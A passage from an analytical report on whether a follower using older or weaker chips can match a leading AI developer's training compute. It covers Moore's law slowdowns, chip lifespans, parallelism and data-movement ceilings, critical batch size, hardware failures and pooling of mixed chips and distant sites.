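Developers can also train for longer, and slower progress in chips gives them a reason to. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting early leaves more time to train, and waiting means better chips. If the compute a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*<sub>H</sub>, a run that starts at time *S* and ends at *T* delivers an amount proportional to

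e^(*g*<sub>H</sub>*S*) × (*T* − *S*)

This is largest when the length of the run, *T* − *S*, equals 1/*g*<sub>H</sub>. With *g*<sub>H</sub> estimated at 0.281 per year, the best run lasts 3.6 years, and if chips improved half as fast, it would last twice as long. A slowdown therefore seems to favour a follower willing to run older chips for years.

But algorithms improve too, and a developer who starts a long run is committed to the methods available at the start. Epoch AI later updated the estimate, assuming that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips' performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.35. The longest worthwhile run is then 8.6 months. Without any progress in chips, it would rise only to about 11 months, so the follower would gain about a quarter more compute from longer runs, and the leader would gain the same.

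Run length will probably soon stop adding to growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. That would lower *G* even without a slowdown in chips, unless developers respond by adding chips faster. So if training compute later grows more slowly, Moore's law may not be the reason.

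#### The cases again, with the lag

The table assumes that the two sides start at the tenfold ratio, that both increase their spending 3.5-fold a year, and that the price of a chip stays the same. The lag is how much earlier the leader had the compute that the follower has after five years.

| Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Ratio of compute after five years | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve 25% a year | Improve 25% a year | 10 | 1.6 years |
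| Stall | Improve 25% a year | 3.3 | 0.9 years |
| Improve 25% a year | Stuck | 31 | 2.3 years |
| Improve 10% a year | Stuck | 16 | 2.1 years |
| Stall | Stall | 10 | 1.8 years |

For a follower stuck on older chips, a slowdown nearly halves the ratio of the leader's compute to its own but shortens the lag by only about three months, because the leader's compute is also growing more slowly. A follower whose chips keep improving does best, but it remains almost a year behind because the leader still has 3.3 times as many chips, an advantage that a slowdown in chip improvement can't remove.

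The results change if the leader spends more to make up for the lack of chip progress. A leader whose chips used to improve by 25% a year can keep its compute growing at the old rate by increasing its budget 4.4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. If the follower can't do the same, the ratio changes as if the leader's chips had never stalled. After five years the leader would be spending three times as much as it otherwise would, so it can keep this up only as long as someone is willing to fund it.

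### Cheaper computing helps both sides

Followers benefit from Moore's law too, because it makes existing models cheaper to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of falling costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that training a model of a given quality takes less money, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which lets the biggest spenders move further ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same two effects for methods that need less data.

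In the model, hardware turns money into operations and algorithms turn operations into performance:

performance = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(investment))

Here *f*<sub>h</sub> is how much compute the investment buys and *f*<sub>a</sub> is what the algorithms achieve with it. Both improve over time. Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with constant budgets, one large, one moderate and one small. As efficiency improves, the largest spender is the first to reach some new capability. The moderate spender reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it too, but by then the largest spender has reached more advanced capabilities. As an example of falling costs, they note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

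A slowdown of Moore's law would weaken both effects. The leader's new models would arrive more slowly, but a smaller developer would also wait longer before it could afford to copy them. With algorithms improving threefold a year and performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold, the cost of reproducing a given model falls tenfold in about a year and a half. If only algorithms improved, it would take over two years.

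The basic model assumes that everyone has equal access to better hardware. Pilz and colleagues relax this assumption for companies that design their own chips or keep their algorithms secret, and export controls similarly limit China's access. A follower that cannot buy the leader's new chips gets little of the access effect from them, so it loses less when they stop getting cheaper. In this model, a slowdown is therefore better for China than for a small American company that rents Nvidia's latest chips. China's own costs depend on how cheaply Chinese factories can make chips, and those factories can keep improving after TSMC's have stalled.

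Pilz and colleagues show why a limit on how good models can get helps followers so much. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute gains the leader almost nothing there, while falling costs let everyone else reach the same level. A limit on the speed of chips does not have this effect by itself, because the leader can still buy more chips, and its models keep improving as long as extra compute makes them better. Its progress would still slow, perhaps by more than its spending suggests. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

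### Old chips that stay useful for longer

Old chips keep more of their value when new ones are only slightly better. After five years, an old chip does a third of the work of a new one if chips improve by 25% a year, but more than three-fifths if they improve by 10%. With slower improvement, a follower that buys or makes chips today could therefore build up a useful stock over several years instead of replacing its chips every few years.

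How long chips stay useful is disputed even at the present pace. CITP Blog's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton University, argues that three-year-old chips are economically obsolete even if they still work, because Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100. The investor Michael Burry estimates that big technology companies will understate the depreciation of their equipment by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Analysts at Alpine Macro replied that new software also speeds up older processors such as the A100. Amazon raised the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). But from 2025 it cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, according to IntuitionLabs.

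CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) made the strongest prediction: once Blackwell chips were plentiful, running H100s in data centres short of power would make no sense "at any rental price". So far, rental prices have risen instead. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* reports that an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and later for close to $3, and that prices for the still older A100 strengthened too. These are approximate prices from a minor outlet, and they reflect a shortage of computing rather than a slowdown in chips. But they show that customers will pay for old chips when they can't get enough new ones.

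Retiring a chip makes sense when power is scarce and a better chip could use the same grid connection. Replacing H100s with B200s, for example, gives about 59% more computing from the same power. When power is plentiful, there is usually no need to retire the older chips, because their electricity costs only a tiny part of what they earn. An H100 draws 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses seven cents of electricity an hour. A follower with spare electricity can therefore keep old chips running longer than a leader without it.

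The longer life of chips already in service is a poor reason to build a new cluster of outdated ones, because the builder also has to pay for the chips. In Epoch AI's figures, quarterly spending on H100s and the similar H200s fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion at the end of 2025, as Blackwell chips replaced them. Nvidia's shift in production probably explains some of that fall.

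Longer chip life also helps the leader, which owns far more old chips. If nobody ever threw a chip away, the ratio of the two sides' computing power would move towards the ratio of their total purchases. The follower could then catch up only by adding more computing power each year than the leader, for long enough to offset the leader's earlier purchases. It also could not count on buying the leader's old chips. CITP Blog notes that a buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies as the likely sellers. If chips improve more slowly, those companies have less reason to sell.

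### Can the leader keep adding chips?

The leader can run more chips in parallel too, and it already does. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of the growth can come from adding chips rather than improving them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the total computing power of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, shipped by Google's supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so better chips contributed only a factor of about 1.2.

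But better chips have also slowed the growth of the leader's costs and power needs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year and their power needs every 13 months. If chips stopped improving, cost and power would also have to double every nine months to keep up that pace, growing by about 150% a year instead of roughly 100%.

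Money may run short first. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. They can borrow or draw on savings, but lenders and shareholders will want to see a return. Construction takes time as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it:

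- Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year.
- Investments of $3 billion need a new data centre, which takes one to two years.
- At $10 billion to $30 billion, companies need very large sites and power plants, which take two to three years.
- At around $300 billion they need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster due around 2030 on the trend would arrive around 2035 instead. The evidence is thin, and the article mentions that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Spending had not slowed by late 2026 either. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, whereas the article had assumed 2.2-fold growth for OpenAI. Growth in the total supply of new computing has already slowed, though, from sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some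 signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

For a while, leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a bigger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which leaves room for a three- to fivefold increase even if the total doesn't grow. They can also devote more of their compute to training, but Epoch AI expected that shift to keep training compute growing fivefold a year for only another one to two years.

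An earlier attempt to predict a limit on AI from a hardware limit failed quickly. In 2023 *Asterisk* calculated that if memory speeds kept growing at their usual rate and developers didn't let the time spent on memory more than double, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030. Training compute has been growing fivefold every year. *Asterisk* had also listed ways around the limit, including algorithms that use memory less often.

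The same limits apply to the follower, which needs more chips and electricity for the same amount of compute. The leader's limits would close the gap only if the follower could keep adding computing power faster than the leader after the leader ran short of money, power or sites.

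## Can many weaker chips do the work of fewer strong ones in a single training run?

Catching up here means putting as much compute into one training run as the leader does. Three older chips can replace one of the leader's that is three times as fast only if utilisation stays as high, which gets harder as a run spreads over more chips.

### Dividing the work

A language model is a stack of layers, each consisting mainly of large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Training adjusts these numbers, which are the model's parameters. In each training step, the chips take a batch of text, split it into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass it through the layers one after another to predict what comes next. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. Finally, they adjust the parameters, and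 the next step starts with a new batch.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide this work among chips and argues that there are no others.

| Form | What each group of chips holds | What the groups exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Gradients for every parameter | Once per step |
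| Tensor parallelism | A block of each weight matrix | Partial results for every token | In every layer, forwards and backwards |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of a layer for every token | Wherever one group's layers end |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts" | The output of a layer for every token | Whenever the next expert is on another chip |

In data parallelism, the groups add up their gradients at the end of each step so that all copies of the model change identically. Each copy receives about two numbers per parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, that is 1.6 terabytes per step, shared among the chips holding the copy. Because this exchange happens only once per step, data parallelism tolerates slow links best. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes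 a test run at Meta that used it to spread training over about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. The run kept the chips for each of its 12 copies close together and sent only gradients between buildings, where delays are 30 times as long as within a rack.

Tensor parallelism needs much better links, because chips that share a matrix each calculate only part of a sum and have to add the parts together before the next multiplication can begin. Developers therefore usually keep it within a server, where the links are fastest. Cutting the matrix into squares instead of strips slows the growth in total traffic, which then rises only with the square root of the number of chips.

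Pipeline parallelism moves little data but leaves chips idle. The group with the last layers has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it, so developers cut the batch into small pieces and send them through one after another. With *p* groups and *m* pieces, the simplest schedule gives

idle share = (*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *m*)

Eight groups are idle 47% of the time when working on eight pieces and 11% of the time when working on 56. A newer schedule eliminates the idle time by postponing calculations that no other group is waiting for, but it needs more memory and at least 2*p* − 1 pieces for *p* groups.

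Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain several sub-networks called experts. Each token passes through only one or a few experts, so different chips can hold different ones. Large runs combine several of the four forms of parallelism, because dividing the work in several ways at once takes less communication than dividing it very finely in one way.

### What has to happen in sequence

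Each token has to pass through a model's layers in order. Pipeline parallelism lets different layers work on different tokens at the same time, but it doesn't shorten the sequence for any one token. Training steps also have to run in order, because each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced. More chips can therefore split up the width of the layers and the batch, but they can't reduce the number of layers or steps that have to run one after another.

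Splitting the work into smaller pieces also makes each chip less efficient. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* numbers on a side takes *n*³ multiplications but moves only about 3*n*² numbers to and from memory, so small matrices need more data moved per multiplication. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications of 8-bit numbers, each with an addition, in the time it takes to move one byte, so its matrices have to be about 900 numbers on a side to keep it busy.

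### The ceiling on the size of a run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used these constraints to calculate how large a three-month training run can be. With 2024 technology, utilisation starts to fall seriously above about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time. Runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible, however many chips a developer has.

The calculation begins with the smallest piece of work that keeps a chip busy. Call it a square block of a weight matrix with *w* numbers on a side, which the chip applies to *n* tokens at a time. A given model and batch contain only a limited number of such pieces, and this limits how many chips can work efficiently:

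number of chips = (*b* × parameters) / (4*LE* × *w*²*n*)

Here *b* is the number of tokens in a batch, *L* the number of layers (strictly, of blocks with two weight matrices each) and *E* the number of experts per layer, which is 1 for an ordinary model. If each chip does *C* operations a second for a time *t*, the cluster's total is the number of chips times *Ct*. The model, for its part, needs an amount of compute that grows with the square of its size, because the usual rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Setting what the chips can do equal to what the model needs gives the largest efficient run:

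*T* = 1/(960*E*) × (*b*/*L* × *Ct*/(*w*²*n*))²

The equation counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation, so doubling the result gives FLOP.

The chip's bandwidth determines how small the pieces can be. For each piece, a chip performs 6*w*²*n* operations and receives 8*wn* numbers from other chips. The arithmetic and the transfers take equally long when

*w* = 4*C* / (3*B*<sub>net</sub>)

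where *B*<sub>net</sub> is its network bandwidth in numbers per second. With a smaller block, the chip would wait for the network. The chip also has to read and write a gradient for every weight in the block each time it processes *n* tokens, which takes as long as the arithmetic when *n* = *C*/*B*<sub>mem</sub>, where *B*<sub>mem</sub> is its memory bandwidth in each direction. Inserting both values shows how the ceiling depends on the chip:

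*T* ∝ (*B*<sub>net</sub>² × *B*<sub>mem</sub> / *C*²)²

A chip that is a third as good in all three respects has a ceiling one-ninth as high. A follower using such chips needs three times as many as the leader to match a given run, but the largest cluster it can use efficiently has only a third as many chips as the leader's. Huawei's 910C has a third of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B200 and two-fifths of the memory bandwidth, so it is in roughly this position if its network links are also about a third as fast.

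If a chip has a third of the arithmetic speed but equal bandwidth, its ceiling is 81 times as high, because it needs less data to stay busy. The leader's fast chips still do at least as much work as slow ones with the same links, even when they have to wait for data, but the follower wastes less of its chips' capacity. Network bandwidth matters most, and halving it lowers the ceiling by a factor of 16. A follower whose factories are stuck at an old node should therefore spend heavily on links and memory, if it can get them.

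A longer run also helps, because the ceiling rises with the square of the run's length. With chips a third as good, a follower could match the ceiling of the leader's three-month run by training for nine months. That is slightly longer than Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months for a worthwhile run.

### Older servers in the same equation

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph applied the equation to three generations of Nvidia servers. They treated each eight-chip server as a single chip because the links between servers are the tightest constraint. They assumed a 100-layer model trained in batches of 4 million tokens.

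| Server | Arithmetic (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Network (billion numbers/s) | Memory (trillion numbers/s) | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1.0 | 25 | 1.8 | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 2.5 | 100 | 3.1 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 | 7.9 | 200 | 6.7 | 2 × 10²⁸ |

The 7 nm A100 has a slightly higher ceiling on training compute than the newer H100. The H100 has three times the A100's arithmetic speed but only about twice its network and memory bandwidth, which lowers the ceiling by about a quarter. A more detailed simulation, which set the ceiling at the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain, gave nearly the same results. For mixture-of-experts models, the simulated ceiling was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the A100 and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the H100.

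Reaching the ceiling in three months would take about 2.6 million H100s at full speed, or more than ten million A100s. Actual runs have been much smaller. In Meta's test, 98,000 H100s each sustained about 450 trillion FLOP/s, which would add up to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months without interruptions. That is almost 60 times below the H100's ceiling and six times below the ceiling of a chip a third as good. A follower with enough of these weaker chips could therefore match a run of this size without losing much to data movement.

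The margin may not last. If the largest training run used about 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2024 and run size grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, the largest run would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. That figure is an extrapolation, not the size of a known run, but a run that size would already be at the ceiling for chips a third as good as the H100. Runs would reach the H100's ceiling about a year later.

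Above the ceiling, each extra chip adds less compute than the one before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. At that rate, tripling a run's compute takes roughly four to five times as many chips.

### Delays that faster chips don't shorten

The 10³¹ limit comes from latency. A chip needs a few microseconds to start and finish even the smallest piece of work, and a few more to send the result to another chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate the total at 9 microseconds, based partly on their own measurements of an A100.

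Each training step of a model with 100 layers requires at least 400 matrix multiplications in sequence, which together take 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion steps therefore fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for 440 trillion parameters at the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. That run would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding more chips could not make a larger one finish within three months.

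Keeping the chips busy as well lowers the limit by a factor of nine, to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP:

*T* = 1/(960*E*) × (*b*/*L* × *t*/*t*<sub>L</sub>)²

where *t*<sub>L</sub> is the 9-microsecond delay. The chip's speed does not appear in this equation, so a follower with slow chips faces the same latency limit as the leader if its delays are equally short. If they are twice as long, its limit is a quarter as high.

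This limit is too far away to matter yet, because a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Bandwidth becomes a problem sooner, but better networks can help a lot. In the simulation, connecting all H100s at the speed of the links inside a server raised the ceiling from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Also cutting delays to a tenth raised it to 5 × 10³¹. Designers of supernodes, which are large groups of chips with fast links throughout, are trying to approach the first of these improvements.

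### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has tested the ceiling, and doing so would take millions of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust the equation only to within a factor of ten or a hundred, because it squares most of its inputs. The comparison between two chips is more reliable, because the batch size, the number of layers and the length of the run cancel out.

Most of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplifications make large runs look easier than they are. They ignore broken chips, assume that tokens spread evenly over the experts, and leave out some of the calculations that relate the words of a text to one another. However, developers might find ways to train models with fewer but wider layers. Halving the number of layers would quadruple the ceiling, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would harm the model.

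The largest uncertainty in the estimate is whether 4 million tokens is the right batch size, because the ceiling rises with the square of the batch size.

### The critical batch size

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, because random differences between texts average out. When the batch is small, doubling it lets a run reach the same quality in half as many steps. When the batch is large enough, the gradient is already so accurate that adding more data to the batch barely improves it. Sam McCandlish and colleagues named the turning point the critical batch size in 2018 and proposed a way to estimate it from the noise in the gradients.

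Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula from that work for the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given quality:

tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + batch / critical batch)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens. Suppose a model needs at least 10 trillion tokens and its critical batch size is 10 million tokens. Training at that batch size would take 20 trillion tokens, or 2 million steps.

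| Batch (million tokens) | Tokens needed (trillion) | Steps (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 15 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 110 | 1.1 |

Now suppose the leader trains with a batch of 5 million tokens on 100,000 chips. The follower has 300,000 chips, each a third as fast, and gives each chip as many tokens per step as the leader does. Its batch is then 15 million tokens, and it needs 25 trillion tokens to the leader's 15 trillion. The run therefore takes two-thirds longer, even though the two have equal aggregate compute. If the follower kept adding chips and enlarging the batch, it could approach the leader's training time but never match it. The leader takes 3 million steps, while the follower would need at least 1 million however large its batch, and each of its steps takes three times as long.

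The follower can avoid this penalty by keeping the batch at 5 million tokens and giving each chip a third as many. But each chip then works on smaller pieces, and it stays busy only if its bandwidth hasn't fallen along with its arithmetic speed. The penalty also depends on the size of the leader's batch. If the leader used only 1 million tokens per batch, a follower who tripled that would need 18% more tokens instead of 67%.

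#### Recent measurements

Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained hundreds of small models and found that the critical batch grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and hardly at all with model size. An earlier study using quite different methods found almost the same exponent. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise attributes the critical batch's growth with compute mostly to the larger number of tokens.

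A follower can put more chips to work at once by training a smaller model on four times as many tokens, which doubles the critical batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found that such models can be the best choice for a developer in a hurry, even though they take more compute to reach the same quality.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch more directly. They took copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, and trained each copy a little further with different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch as the largest one that did not noticeably worsen the loss, a measure of the error in the model's predictions. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. McCandlish's method of estimating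 it from noise gave values several orders of magnitude too low. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly better result.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) also suggests that the limit on batch size is high. In a run of only 10.4 billion tokens, batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens all gave nearly the same loss, so the critical batch size was above 2 million tokens.

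These results suggest that 4 million tokens is too low for a large run. With Merrill and colleagues' figure of 17 million, the H100's ceiling would be about 18 times as high, or 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The square-root rule gives a similar figure. For a model with the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the rule makes the critical batch grow with the fourth root of training compute. This is between the sixth root, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed in their main simulation, and roughly the cube root, their optimistic alternative. Using the fourth root in their general equation puts the H100's ceiling at about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that of a chip a third as good at about 3 × 10²⁸.

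This helps the follower, since it moves the ceiling for weak chips well above the training runs of 2026. But it relies on experiments with models of at most 7 billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues also saw the critical batch size level off during training, and they could not tell whether this fits the square-root rule.

### Failures

With *n* times as many chips, something breaks about *n* times as often. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a network link that lasts five years on average. In a cluster with 100,000 such links, the first fails within half an hour. In ordinary training, a single failure stops every chip, because each depends on the others' results. Developers regularly save the state of the model, and after a failure they replace the broken part and resume from the last saved state.

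Failures were already a nuisance in smaller clusters. Meta spent 56% of its OPT-175B model's training time dealing with them, according to a survey that *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites. Meta's later Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters ran on 16,000 H100s. Hardware caused 78% of its failures, according to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that, over 54 days, Meta traced six interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error.

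Salpekar and colleagues give more recent figures for a training job on about 32,000 chips. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine times a day across the whole cluster, with eight chips per server. It still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Faulty high-bandwidth memory was the most common cause of interruptions, at 23%. Silent corruption and similar numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines, sometimes after several days.

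At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes, so by their figure failures seem to increase faster than the number of chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 minutes. Recovery also takes longer in larger clusters. Re-establishing the connections between chips took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and the whole recovery took up to ten minutes. Losing ten minutes out of every 18 would leave 44% of the time for training.

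At that point, more chips can make a run slower. If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips *N* and each one stops everything for ten minutes, the useful work is proportional to

*N* × (1 − *N*/180,000)

The cluster would get the most training done with 90,000 chips. With 180,000, it would fail again as soon as it had recovered. A follower that needed 300,000 weak chips to match 100,000 strong ones could not train this way.

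Meta's remedy was to keep most of the cluster working when a chip fails. Only the failed chip's copy of the model drops out, while the other 11 continue. The copy later fetches the current parameters from its neighbours and rejoins. Salpekar and colleagues tested this once on the full cluster by deliberately stopping one copy. The whole cluster stopped for about three minutes in total instead of ten, which would raise useful training time from 44% to 80%. They expect to save another minute and a half by fixing two faults they found. A long test at full size was beyond their resources, so they checked the effect on model quality with only 256 chips and found no lasting harm.

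With three-minute stops, the most productive cluster size rises from 90,000 chips to 300,000, ignoring the work lost while a copy is out of service. But a cluster that size would still waste half its time. The follower's 300,000 weak chips would do as much work as 50,000 of the leader's chips running without interruption, while the leader's 100,000 would do as much as 83,000. To match the leader, the follower would have to shorten its stops further or use more reliable chips.

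Chips can also slow down without failing, which delays all the others. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Joining more chips with fast links can also make failures more damaging. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* found in simulations that a single failure disables more of the cluster when more chips share each matrix.

The comparison so far assumes that weak chips fail as often as strong ones, but older chips may be more reliable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of clusters in use where H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s, possibly because the H100s had more than twice as much memory. At that rate, three A100s would have about as many of these errors as the one H100 they replace. They would still need more cables, network equipment and servers, which can also fail.

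## Can older chips be pooled across generations and sites, or split among separate runs?

A follower is unlikely to have 300,000 identical chips in one building. It buys different kinds over the years and puts them wherever it finds power. It can still train one model on a mixture of chips or link distant sites into one run, and either would help it match the compute behind the leader's largest models. It can also give each group of chips a separate job. This won't produce the largest model, but it suits much of the other work needed to develop one.

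### One run on mixed chips

Chips in a training run have to wait for the slowest among them, which engineers call stragglers. Suppose half of a cluster's chips run at full speed and the other half at a third of it. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones finish early and wait, so the whole cluster runs at one-third speed. The developer would do better to switch the slow chips off, because the fast half alone delivers half of what a fully fast cluster would. If each chip gets work in proportion to its speed, all of them finish together, and the average speed is

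½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔

The slow chips then add a third to what the fast ones do alone. Real chips behave similarly. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) reports that mixtures of Nvidia's H800s and A100s trained 1.79 times as fast on average when the work was divided unevenly between them as they did under a standard program that treats all chips alike.

Matching each chip's share of the work to its speed is harder in practice. The usual method gives faster chips more of the model's layers, but layers take up memory, and a faster chip doesn't always have more memory. Moving whole layers also allows only coarse adjustments. If eight groups of chips share a 40-layer model equally, each group holds five layers, so moving one layer changes a group's work by 20%.

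*ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting losses on two versions of a Huawei chip, the 910B2 and the 910B3. The 910B2 is 1.2 times as fast as the 910B3 but has the same amount of memory. When existing methods divided a model with 175 billion parameters among 1,024 of these chips, the slowest took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, and up to 32% of the computing power sat idle. Much of the imbalance arose because some chips lacked the memory to store results and had to recalculate them.

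Yu and colleagues divided the data instead. They put copies of the model on groups of chips of different speeds and gave each group a share of the batch to match its speed. A batch can be split much more finely than a model. For example, DeepSeek-V3's batches had at least 251 times as many pieces as the model had layers. Training ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast as with the older methods, and the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model differed by only about 0.1%.

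These speed-ups don't measure how much of the chips' combined speed a mixed run keeps. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *H2* for a 100-billion-parameter model at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They used four unnamed types of chip from different makers and first trained on 256 chips of each type separately.

| Chip | Peak speed relative to an A100 | Memory | Tokens per second per chip |
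|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5–1 | 96 GB | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5–1 | 64 GB | 143.7 |
| C | below 0.5 | 32 GB | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5–2 | 32 GB | 99.5 |

Chip D has the highest rated speed but loses much of it because it has too little memory. Chip C is about a third as fast as A or B. If all 1,024 chips had run at C's pace in a joint run, they would have reached 43% of the four separate runs' combined speed. Tang and colleagues gave each type of chip different layers and settings and reached 77% with the same batch of 2 million tokens, and 104% with a batch of 8 million. A mixed run can exceed 100% because chips with plenty of memory handle the stages that need it most, so the other chips don't have to. But a batch larger than the critical batch size wastes some computation, so 77% is the safer estimate for a run already at that limit.

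Chips bought at different times may also have only slow links between them. In *HARP*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) linked a group of A100s to a group of older V100s, up to 64 chips in total, at 5 gigabits per second. They divided the model more finely and sent data while the chips were still calculating. The mixed cluster trained about as fast as a uniform cluster with the same total peak speed and links 40 times as fast.

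Mixing Nvidia's chips with those of other makers has given uneven results in small tests:

- In *HetCCL* (2026), adding two servers with another maker's chips to two servers with Nvidia A800s raised training speed by 56%. Doubling the number of servers again, from four to eight, added at most another 51%.
- *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports 94% to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system. Its AMD chips were nearly as fast as the Nvidia ones to begin with, so this mainly tests the communication between brands.

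The largest of these tests used a few thousand chips, while Meta has trained on 98,000, so pooling old and new chips is workable but unproven at that larger scale. At best, pooling gives a follower roughly the combined speed of the chips it already has, and the leader can pool its older chips too.

### One run across distant sites

Data parallelism is the natural way to divide a run among sites because the sites exchange gradients only once per step. A developer can keep that exchange from slowing the run too much by building faster links or exchanging gradients less often.

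Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out the cost of faster links for an imaginary 10-gigawatt cluster, with data centres beside 23 American gas power plants joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The cluster trains a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Light travels the length of the fibre in 24 milliseconds, but the gradients are so large that exchanging them in about 220 milliseconds requires links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would lengthen training by at most 5% and cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

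The plan depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller experiments. With DeepSeek-V3's largest batch of 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds. The exchange would take almost as long as the calculation, and training could take up to 80% longer unless the two overlapped.

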